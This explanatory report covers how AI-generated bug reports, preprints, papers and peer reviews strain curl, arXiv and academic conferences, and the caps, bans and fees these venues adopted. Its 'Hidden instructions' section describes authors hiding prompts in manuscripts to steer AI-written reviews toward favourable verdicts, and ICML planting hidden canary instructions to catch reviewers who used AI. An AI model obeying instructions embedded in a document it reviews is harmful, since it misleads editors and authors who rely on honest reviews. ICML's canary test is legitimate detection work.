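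Attackers can read the public page too, and will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. The added risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because curl already put fixes for minor flaws in its public code before each release, without labeling them as security fixes. Someone might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but Stenberg considers that unlikely because researchers almost never understate their findings.

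The team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But reporters can appeal within the CVE system, and if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, somebody else will. The maintainers have instead become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Many reports describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

According to *Daniel's week* (14 November 2026), people had submitted more than 50 reports in public by mid-November, and 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. The reports may include 45 from a single scan. The following week, people submitted eight reports, none of which identified a real vulnerability.

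Stenberg also reports in *Daniel's week* (21 November 2026) that volunteers were picking up public bug reports and submitting fixes. More than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record. The new policy can explain only a little of this record because it was less than a month old. Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing other people's work.

curl has meanwhile put up a barrier to code. A proposed code change is called a pull request, and in January Stenberg had said that these were not a problem, because no person had to look at one until it had passed about 200 automated checks. By October he was seeing a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests of uneven quality. Many came with long generated explanations, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand their own changes. Each contributor may now have only two open at once, whether or not they use AI.

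### A scan with 45 claimed vulnerabilities

The 45 reports came from the AI company Anthropic, which had earlier found a high-severity flaw in curl. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and curl joined at the end of October. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers assessed the first batch.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
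|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 41 were real problems, but only five were actually vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The suggested patch for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the weakness that the finding described.

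About 43% of the other reports curl received in 2026 described ordinary bugs, roughly half the share in the scan. Part of the difference comes from curl's stricter standard for vulnerabilities, since the team might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a few months earlier. The pattern was similar in a smaller sample, a list of 22 issues that the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, gave curl in June. The team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg wrote *Daniel's week* (12 June 2026).

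The scan still improved curl, because the maintainers want to fix ordinary bugs too. But somebody had to read all 45 reports, which were too long as usual, and most of the suggested patches needed human work. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing, and nobody had analysed another 23 findings that Anthropic had labelled as ordinary bugs from the start. Stenberg points out that the reported bugs were mostly theoretical, whereas users typically report problems they have run into. He might reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial.

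### Restrictions in other projects

Some open-source projects have gone further and stopped accepting code from outsiders. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) names tldraw and Flue, whose maintainers refuse outside pull requests partly because most of these are AI-generated, and would rather have their own AI agents write the changes. This makes some sense if the outsider would only have asked a similar model to write them. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and requests) and almost 800 pull requests by late June, and its maintainers assigned agents to the backlog.

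Paid contributions have suffered outside curl too. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, ended its programme of paying contributors. Contributors can also be motivated by job prospects. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), who maintains another project, points out that GitHub displays people's contributions on their profiles, where recruiters look for them. Ending a bounty would not discourage a job seeker who asks a model to find projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes, without ever using the software.

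Outright bans on generated contributions are less common. Chiang cites Open Source Says No, a catalogue of 221 widely used projects, 24 of which had a ban by 20 November 2026. Most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The catalogue quotes the policy of stb, a set of code libraries, which bars even bug reports that AI has helped to analyse. Under that rule, curl would have rejected every vulnerability report it received in the months before October.

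GitHub has given maintainers more control in stages. Chiang lists the changes:

- By 12 February 2026, a project could accept pull requests only from collaborators, the people it has already given permission to change its code, or turn pull requests off.
- From 17 June, it could cap how many pull requests each outsider had open, and exempt people it trusted.
- From 29 June, it could let only collaborators open issues.
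- From 28 October, it could automatically exempt people from the cap if their accounts were old enough or it had already accepted enough of their work.

Chiang is most concerned about the limit on issues, because people who can't program mainly use them to report problems. He also warns against treating any of these limits as a security measure. In two recent attacks on widely used software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious versions came from developer accounts that the projects already trusted.

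## arXiv and other preprint servers

arXiv is a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers for anyone to read before a journal has reviewed them. Like curl, it relies on volunteers to check what strangers send in. It opened in 1991 and holds about three million papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it restricted submissions four times, citing AI-generated papers as a reason for at least three of the restrictions.

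### Moderation and endorsement

In peer review, a journal sends a paper to experts, who spend hours or days checking its methods and conclusions and often ask for changes. arXiv's moderators do much less. Before a paper goes public, they check whether it is original research of interest to the field, meets basic scholarly standards, and is in the right category. They can decline a paper or move it to another category, but they don't give feedback. A paper with a wrong result can pass if it looks like competent work.

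Someone new to a field on arXiv needs an endorsement from an established author in that field, who vouches that the newcomer belongs to the research community but doesn't certify that the paper is correct. For years arXiv waived this requirement for most people with a university email address, so mainly outsiders had to find an endorser.

Both checks take little work, which is how arXiv has stayed free and fast. But moderators who only glance at a paper rely heavily on how it looks, and Singh (2025), who visited arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg at Cornell University, argues that presentation is no longer as reliable a guide as it was.

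### The growth in submissions

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its latest restriction, gives the number of submissions for September of three different years. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) gives the figure for November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the row above |
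|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 9–10% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

For almost two years after ChatGPT came out, submissions to arXiv grew at about the same rate as before. The growth rate then roughly quadrupled. At the old rate, arXiv would have received about 25,000 papers in September 2026, some 15,000 fewer than it did.

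AI is the obvious candidate, though probably not the chatbots of 2022, which were mostly useful for polishing text. Gault (2026) notes that researchers now also use language models to analyse large datasets, write code and design parts of experiments. Some have them write the paper as well. 闻乐 (2026), writing in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, recalls how the computer scientist Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool called Prism to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never carried out.

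The growth was fastest in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives this figure for computer science as a whole, but that can't be right. Computer science already made up more than a third of arXiv in 2024, so such a rise would put it above the current total for the whole site. The rise in cs.AI is weaker evidence of generated text than it seems, because many more people now work on AI.

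About 300 volunteers moderate the submissions, according to Cutts. That comes to roughly 135 papers each in September, or four to five a day, on top of their jobs. The same number of moderators would have had 58 papers each in November 2022. September's papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five submissions.

### Four restrictions in twelve months

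arXiv began with the papers that are easiest to generate. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice from 31 October, announced that the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A review article surveys existing research and a position paper argues for a view, so neither needs new data. arXiv maintained that this wasn't technically a new rule. It had never officially accepted either type, though moderators had let some in at their discretion, according to The Decoder. It also said that it might extend the practice to other fields if they had similar problems. In effect, arXiv passed the careful reading on to journals and conferences, which have their own trouble finding reviewers.

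Under the second change, which took effect on 21 January 2026, a university email address is no longer enough for first-time submitters, who must also get an endorsement from an established author in the field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes the astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council at the time, describing the rule as a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

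In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper containing unchecked output from a language model. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Citations to papers that don't exist would count, as would a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. According to Particle News, a moderator has to document the problem, the head of the section has to confirm it, and the author can appeal. After the year is over, arXiv accepts that author's papers only if they have already passed peer review.

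Under the ban, authors may still use language models if they disclose any significant use, and arXiv holds them responsible for everything in the paper, regardless of how it was written.

The fourth restriction applies to everyone. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two new papers per calendar month. Moderators had previously slowed down individual authors at their own discretion, and since 2024 nobody had been allowed more than three papers awaiting a decision at once. 闻乐 sets out the details of the new limit:

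- The two papers can be in any category, but there is one allowance for the whole of arXiv.
- Rejected papers count, because moderators have already spent time on them.
- A paper counts only against the person who submits it, not against the co-authors.
- A paper that its submitter deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count.
- There is no exception for people with a conference deadline or a backlog, whom arXiv advises to plan ahead.

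Boboris explains that authors used to face a "practical limit" on how fast they could produce independent papers, so moderators could easily recognise anyone who far exceeded it. Nobody knows what rate is reasonable for an author with good AI tools. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works this out and improves its moderation.

### Whether a cap can lower the total

arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October 2026, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is often a busy month, but submissions rose by only 4% from September, compared with nearly 18% in 2024, when they reached about 24,200. The cap may therefore have held back several thousand papers, though a single earlier year is weak evidence.

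A cap of this kind blocks only the papers above each person's limit, and most people were probably never near it. Suppose 1,000 people submit 1,240 papers in a month. Of these people, 900 send one paper, 70 send two, 25 send four and 5 send twenty. A strict limit of two would block 50 papers from the people who send four and 90 from the people who send twenty, which together are 11% of all submissions.

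The real effect would be smaller, because the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. If the 25 people who send four papers are heads of laboratories, their students can easily submit the other two. The limit would then remove only the 90 papers from the heaviest submitters, or 7% of the total. With arXiv growing by 40% a year, the total would return to its previous level in less than three months.

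The number of papers per submitter doesn't seem to be public. The closest available evidence is a statement from Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. He told Gault that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks.

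If Dietterich is right, the total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether the cap works. In the example, suppose each paper from the five heaviest submitters takes moderators ten times as long as an ordinary one, because they have to discuss it and answer complaints. Those 100 papers would then take up nearly half of all moderation time. Cutting them to ten would reduce the moderators' work by 42%, but submissions by only 7%.

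The endorsement rule makes the cap harder to evade. Without it, someone with a hundred generated papers could open fifty accounts. Now a real researcher has to vouch for each new account. Authors who already have accounts could still submit many papers by submitting for one another.

### What the extra papers contain

arXiv believes that many of the new submissions fall short of its standards. It has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", more dense papers written by AI, and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Salami papers were a problem long before language models, since universities often reward people for the number of papers they publish. A cap suits this problem quite well, because it gives authors a reason to put the slices back together.

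The best evidence on how language models affect researchers' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They analysed about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). To detect AI use, they compared abstracts from before 2023 with versions written by a language model, then looked for the same differences in word choice in later papers. They counted a researcher as a user from the first paper that showed these signs, and compared that researcher's output with that of similar researchers whose papers showed none.

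Researchers who began using a language model then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% to 89% depending on the server. Writing a paper in a second language takes a lot of time, so one would expect this if the models mainly saved people the work of writing.

The study also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. An elaborate style used to count slightly in an unknown author's favour and may now count against them. Journal publication is an imperfect measure of quality, but this is a serious problem for moderators who have a few minutes per paper.

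Inferring AI use from wording works better for a whole field than for one paper. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences that people write and 5% of those that a model writes. If it appears in 2% of one month's sentences, a model probably wrote about a quarter of that month's sentences, though nobody can tell which ones. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version of this method to estimate that by September 2024 models had written or altered about 22% of the sentences in computer science abstracts.

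Estimating output per researcher requires labelling individual people as AI users or non-users, and mistakes in the labels tend to make AI users look more productive. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of papers, someone who has written two papers has a 10% chance of being mislabelled as a user, and someone who has written ten has a 40% chance. Comparing each person's output before and after their first flagged paper reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A rise in output might also be due to a grant and two new assistants that the researcher got in the same month they started using a chatbot.

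A paper's wording also can't show what the model did. A paper whose author spent a year on an experiment and had a chatbot correct the English may read the same as one that a chatbot generated entirely. People pick up words from chatbots too, and newer models don't write quite like the ones researchers used to calibrate their detectors. Authors who want to hide their use of a chatbot can edit out the obvious signs.

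Even if the 36% is accurate, it is too small to explain arXiv's growth since. If submissions had grown at the old rate until September 2026 and every author had then posted 36% more, arXiv would have received about 34,000 papers, not 40,363. Even that estimate is generous, since many authors were already using chatbots in 2024. The newer tools have probably raised output more than the older ones did. Boboris also reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories, so the growth doesn't come only from new authors.

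The extra papers therefore very likely come both from researchers who can now write up good work faster, especially in a second language, and from people who generate papers in bulk. The proportions are unknown. A useful test would be to have experts grade a random sample of papers from 2024 and another from 2026, without telling them the year. Comparing the rates at which moderators decline papers would be easier but less reliable, since tired moderators may become stricter or more lenient.

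### Other preprint servers

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, stopped taking papers on its general server, OSF Preprints, in August 2025, and Cutts describes the pause as indefinite. Field-specific servers on the same platform stayed open.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, now requires submitters to link their account to an ORCID, a free identification number that connects researchers' publications to their name. This helps moderators see whether a submitter has a record of research. An ORCID proves little by itself, because anyone can register for one in a few minutes.

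SocArXiv also paused submissions of papers about AI. This is a strange barrier because it sorts papers by topic rather than by who or what wrote them. A sociologist who had interviewed office workers about chatbots would have had to wait, while someone could still have submitted a generated paper on voting. The pause makes sense only if the generated papers were concentrated on AI. In that case, moderators could apply it in seconds without having to prove how a paper was written.

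### Objections to the restrictions

Critics worry most about newcomers. In January 2026, an independent researcher complained to arXiv that its endorsement requirement put some groups at a disadvantage, and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv itself would review papers by authors without an endorsement. According to *Open Letter* (2026), the researcher then disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv answered that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the exchange, but a person with no contacts in a field does have to ask strangers for an endorsement, and they have good reason to be suspicious of an unknown author with a polished paper.

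People without a university address already needed an endorsement before January. The change mostly affects people who have an address but no earlier paper on arXiv, such as doctoral students. A student whose supervisor posts there regularly can get an endorsement the same afternoon, but getting one is much harder in a department where nobody uses arXiv. arXiv's *Math Endorsement* describes a partial solution for mathematicians. If a co-author has already submitted a joint paper, the student can claim it and, with a university address, may be endorsed automatically. This doesn't help people who work alone or have no university affiliation.

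arXiv's general reply is that endorsement costs much less than peer review, and that anyone who can't get it may still publish on their own website or in a journal. Well-connected authors have better alternatives. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule on reviews and position papers by inviting the university's computer scientists to post them there. Unaffiliated authors can use Zenodo, a general repository, which is where the independent researcher posted the open letter. But many fewer people browse Zenodo for new physics or computer science, so being free to post there is only modest compensation.

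Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has also required a full English version of every paper, where an English abstract used to be enough. Idrissi, a mathematician, calls this a soft ban on scientific publishing in other languages. The rule affects about 1% of submissions, according to Slashdot, and that share was around 200 papers a month. arXiv said the rule would help papers reach more readers, so this restriction can't be attributed to a flood of submissions.

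arXiv accepts machine translations if they are faithful to the original, as Slator reports. Wijers considers AI translation "good but not good enough" and advises authors to check it. That is awkward for authors whose English is too weak to check it, since arXiv holds them responsible for any errors. A clumsy translation is unlikely to meet the standard for a ban, but a moderator in a hurry might well mistake it for slop.

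The second common objection is that arXiv can't enforce its rules at this scale. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts liked the ban but doubted that anyone could police it. It also described a study, co-authored by Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints. If each paper has 40 references, arXiv received about 1.6 million references in September 2026 alone. Moderators can't check that many by hand. Software could check most of them against databases of published papers, but someone would still have to distinguish invented references from misprints before arXiv banned anyone for a year.

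The ban also catches only careless people. An author who deletes the chatbot's notes and checks that every reference exists can submit a worthless paper without risking suspension. Still, making people check their references has some value, and a few well-publicised bans might persuade others to read their papers before submitting them. Open Access Tracking Project's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes Reese Richardson, who researches scientific fraud, on a more basic difficulty. arXiv's mission is to share research quickly and freely, and checking the quality of papers was never part of it.

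Some critics think arXiv is solving the wrong problem. Avasthi (2026), in a post she disclosed drafting with help from the AI model Claude, objects that the cap makes the amount of science on the record depend on how much time volunteers have. She argues that researchers with AI agents and automated laboratories can now get from one question to the next in days, and that the result is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers.

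Avasthi is right that arXiv chose the limit to suit its moderators. But two papers a month is 24 a year, far more than most researchers write, and the limit doesn't restrict how many results each paper contains. If arXiv let everything through, readers would still have to choose among 40,000 papers a month, and many would probably look for names they already knew. The limit is hardest on a researcher who works alone and can produce three good papers in a month, because there is no co-author to submit the third.

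## Peer review at journals and conferences

Journals and conferences give papers the careful reading that arXiv's moderators don't. Submitting a paper is usually free. A few other researchers review it, mostly without pay, and the author is expected to do the same for someone else. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this work.

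Peer review works only if researchers review roughly in proportion to what they submit. If each paper needs four reviews, a group that doubles its output with AI owes twice as many reviews, but its members can't necessarily read twice as fast. A reviewer who falls behind can give a paper to a chatbot, and the author may then receive a review that nobody has thought through.

### The growth in submissions

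In computer science, conferences review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ICLR, a similar conference, received 19,814 papers for 2026 and needed about 80,000 reviews, according to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). A social media post by Hiemstra (2026) puts ICLR submissions for 2027 at about 60,000. At the same rate, those would need about 240,000 reviews.

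Organisers have responded partly by recruiting more reviewers. Verma reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. At least two-thirds of them had not served the year before. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, gave its reviewers more papers each in May 2026. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, its organisers apologised for the late warning and conceded that the quality of reviews might suffer.

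As with arXiv's AI category, part of the growth comes from more people working in the field. ICML's papers had 76,159 different authors, about three times the number of papers. If the average paper had five authors, the average author was on 1.6 papers. A few people submitting in bulk therefore can't account for most of the growth.

The evidence is better for a management journal, *Organization Science*. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites research finding that the journal's submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of manuscripts with a lot of generated text. Editors were much more likely to reject those manuscripts without sending them to reviewers (a "desk rejection").

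Desk rejection protects reviewers but still takes editors' time. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, describes a 40-page Word document that was sent to a language technology journal but wasn't about language technology at all. Reiter assumes an AI agent submitted it to many venues.

Other authors seem not to have read their own papers. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with problems such as blank placeholders or notes that the results are simulated and must be replaced before submission. Shah notes that this doesn't prove AI was involved. An editor at Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) also invited authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for desk rejection. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. These were ten of the weakest submissions, so we can't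 infer much from them about the average author.

### Papers mined from a health survey

Formulaic papers are harder to reject when the data are real. NHANES is a US government survey that interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year round. Anyone can download the results, and free software can extract and analyse them. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition, such as depression.

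Researchers searched two databases for titles that contained "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two of them screened the results, and a third settled disagreements. This left 341 papers in 147 journals.

| Year | Single-factor papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25 in total |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

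Many of the findings may be flukes. The latest NHANES round has over 700 variables. Someone who tests 700 variables that have nothing to do with depression should expect about 35 of them to look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses to the 28 papers on depression, as if one team had run all 28 tests. Only 13 of the links remained significant. The other 15 may still be real, but people probably ran many more than 28 tests and didn't publish the failures.

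Authors also left out data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, though the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020.

Chatbots don't explain the whole increase, because the number of papers had already tripled between 2021 and 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have had much effect. At an annual rate, the 2024 figure is about three times that of 2023, so the growth was about as fast before chatbots as after them. Suchak and colleagues didn't test whether a language model had written any of the papers. They suspect that some came from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards, 292 had a primary author in China, compared with two of the 25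 before that, which fits an explanation based on incentives to publish. Chatbots may still have helped keep the growth from slowing.

Duplicate papers increased even faster. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and the same condition as another paper. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. If authors chose topics at random, doubling the papers would produce roughly four times as many duplicates, so a 17-fold rise suggests that many people were using the same method to produce papers.

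A reviewer who sees one such paper may find nothing wrong with it. The data are genuine, the method is standard, and the other 27 papers on depression are in other journals. Suchak and colleagues want editors to desk reject more of these papers, and suggest a template for doing so. They would also like NHANES to give each user an account number that papers must cite, as the British health database UK Biobank does for its applications. But registration is clearly not enough, because UK Biobank has its own wave of low-quality papers, according to *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Those papers use genetic variants as stand-ins for something like high cholesterol and link them to a disease, often without explaining the biology.

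That journal responded with guidelines that set conditions for papers based on public datasets and aim to prevent duplicate papers and the misuse of statistics. Its editors were also concerned about manuscripts that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide set of estimates of illness and death. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that NHANES manuscripts had overwhelmed some journals, so the restriction is understandable, though it will make more work for people with a good reason to use the data.

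### How many reviews are generated

Early estimates by Liang and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, suggested that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several computer science conferences. The share was higher among reviews submitted close to the deadline. Liang and colleagues based their estimates on the distribution of words across all the reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, instead trained a detector on old reviews and applied it to newer ones. It flagged very few reviews from before 2022, but about 20% of ICLR reviews and 12% of reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025.

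*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the detection company Pangram estimated that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. The figure depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers.

| Verdict on ICLR 2026 reviews | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
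| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows for certain how AI was used in each review. Both detectors suggest that AI had some part in more than half of the reviews, but they differ by a factor of five on the number authors care about most, which is how many reviewers left the writing to a model. Other researchers tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often classed a person's review as machine-written when AI had only polished it. At a large conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations.

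### The ICML experiment

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it introduced two policies. The strict one banned all use, and the permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the strict policy, and 29% did.

Kim and colleagues used this arrangement for a randomised trial. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random 10% to the strict one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the strict policy and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs, who supervise reviewers, rated them very slightly higher. The extra length may explain about half of the difference in ratings.

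This result offers only limited reassurance about AI in reviewing, because the trial compared policies and many reviewers ignored theirs. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed 59% as human-written for papers moved to the strict policy, compared with 37% for those left under the permissive one, so the strict policy changed only about 22 reviews in 100. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.1 points, the groups' averages would differ by only about 0.02, too little for the trial to detect reliably. The result does make a large effect unlikely, at least for the mostly modest kinds of help that reviewers reported. Russo Latona and colleagues had earlier found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates, but they didn't assign the policy at random.

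There are three very different measures of how many reviewers broke the ban:

- A hidden test, described below, flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the strict policy.
- In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted using a model.
- Pangram classed 48% of a sample of strict-policy reviews as generated or mixed.

The survey's figure is probably too low, since it left out the reviewers ICML had caught and others may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules. Pangram's figure may be too high. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% also reported at least one use that it prohibited. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known what was allowed.

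### Hidden instructions

Reviewers who paste a manuscript into a chatbot also give its author a chance to influence the review. The author can hide a request for a favourable verdict in the file, where a person won't notice it but a model will read it. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that machine-review tools are vulnerable to manipulation more generally. A few ICML reviewers said they had used a language model to look for such requests.

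To detect reviews written with AI, ICML's organisers hid instructions in every paper under the strict policy, telling any model that read the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. If both phrases appeared in a review, someone checked it by hand. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about one in 10,000, far lower than with any detector that judges style.

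ICML caught 398 reviewers breaking its rules and rejected 497 papers that they had authored. The penalty gave people a strong reason to follow the rules, but co-authors who had done nothing wrong presumably lost their papers too. Several survey respondents praised the test used to catch the reviewers but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

### Limits and fees

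Conferences limited submissions before chatbots were common. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists caps of ten papers per author at the AI conference IJCAI in 2018 and the data-mining conference WSDM in 2021. Generated text can't have caused those caps, though it has clearly contributed to the many that journals introduced in 2026.

The clearest case is the *American Journal of Political Science*, which since 4 November 2026 has barred anyone from being an author on more than three submissions in any twelve months, with one extra on request. Its announcement, *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), begins with how much easier AI has made it to write papers. Submissions had risen 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months. The editors knew of nobody who had recently published more than three articles there in a year,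 so they expect to lose very little. They advise people with more papers to send them to more suitable journals, which shifts the work of reviewing them elsewhere.

Submission fees are rarer than caps. The *California Management Review* began charging them in September 2026 after its caps had proved insufficient, according to Lawford, who also compares the two methods mathematically. Suppose every author has ten papers, each equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. If everyone submits everything, the average quality is 0.5. If authors can submit only two papers each, they choose their best, and the average rises to 0.86. A fee that produces the same number of submissions raises it to 0.90, because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four and an author with none can stay out.

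The fee works better than the limit only if it deters everyone about equally. In the simplest version of Lawford's model, the limit works better once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the average. Sensitivity surely differs by more than that between a student paying out of pocket and a professor with a grant. As AI gives everyone more papers to submit, the fee also has to rise to keep the number of submissions constant, and can eventually price some authors out.

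Both results assume that authors know which of their papers are best. Lawford cites some support for this from a study at ICML, in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at judging their absolute chances of acceptance. At another conference, which accepted about a quarter of papers, the median author estimated a 70% chance.

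TMLR's submissions tripled in a year, and many people sent in four to six papers within a week or two. The journal has had a yearly submission quota since July 2026. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) sets out further changes for January 2027. Every author will have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their research, and an automated system will interview some authors before full review. The interview tests how well people understand their work, not how they wrote it, so someone who used AI heavily but carefully should pass. A nervous author, or one who speaks little English, might do worse than they deserve.

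Some venues have become more permissive about generated text. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited it in papers for 2026. For 2027, the conference allows it if authors disclose it and take full responsibility, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026).

### The junior co-author

A cap of this kind can do the most harm to someone who has submitted only one paper. Cao and colleagues give the example of a conference with a limit of ten papers per author. A professor has co-written 11 papers, and the eleventh is also a student's only submission. If the conference rejects that one, the professor loses an eleventh of their papers, but the student loses their only one, and perhaps a thesis chapter or a chance at a job with it. Rejecting any of the professor's other papers instead would leave the professor no worse off and would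 not harm the student.

Sparing the student is easy in this case, but Cao and colleagues prove that with three or more authors there isn't always a fair solution. They call an outcome ideal if everyone over the limit ends up exactly at the limit and everyone else keeps all their papers. Suppose the limit is one and each pair among Ann, Ben and Carla has written one paper together. Each person then has two papers and should keep one. If the conference keeps only Ann and Ben's paper, Carla has none, but if it keeps a second paper, someone has two.

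Conferences can still do much better than rejecting whichever paper came last. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) tests a method that chooses which papers to reject so that as few as possible are lost, and finds that it avoids up to 19% of unnecessary rejections in 11 years of ICLR data. Journals can't easily use this method because papers arrive all year. Under the political science journal's rule, a student whose professor has used all three submissions and the extra one has to wait or leave the professor's name off the paper.

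Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes that a paper count less against each author's submission allowance when it has more co-authors. The amount falls more slowly than it would if each paper were split equally among its authors, because an equal split would let people add names to papers just to submit more. The rule uses the harmonic number *H*, which for five authors is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. In Shah's example, each author has an allowance of 2, and a paper subtracts 0.1 + 0.9/*H* from the allowance of each of its authors. The table shows how many papers an author can submit with that allowance.

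| Authors on each paper | Every paper costs 1 | Cost divided equally | Shah's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

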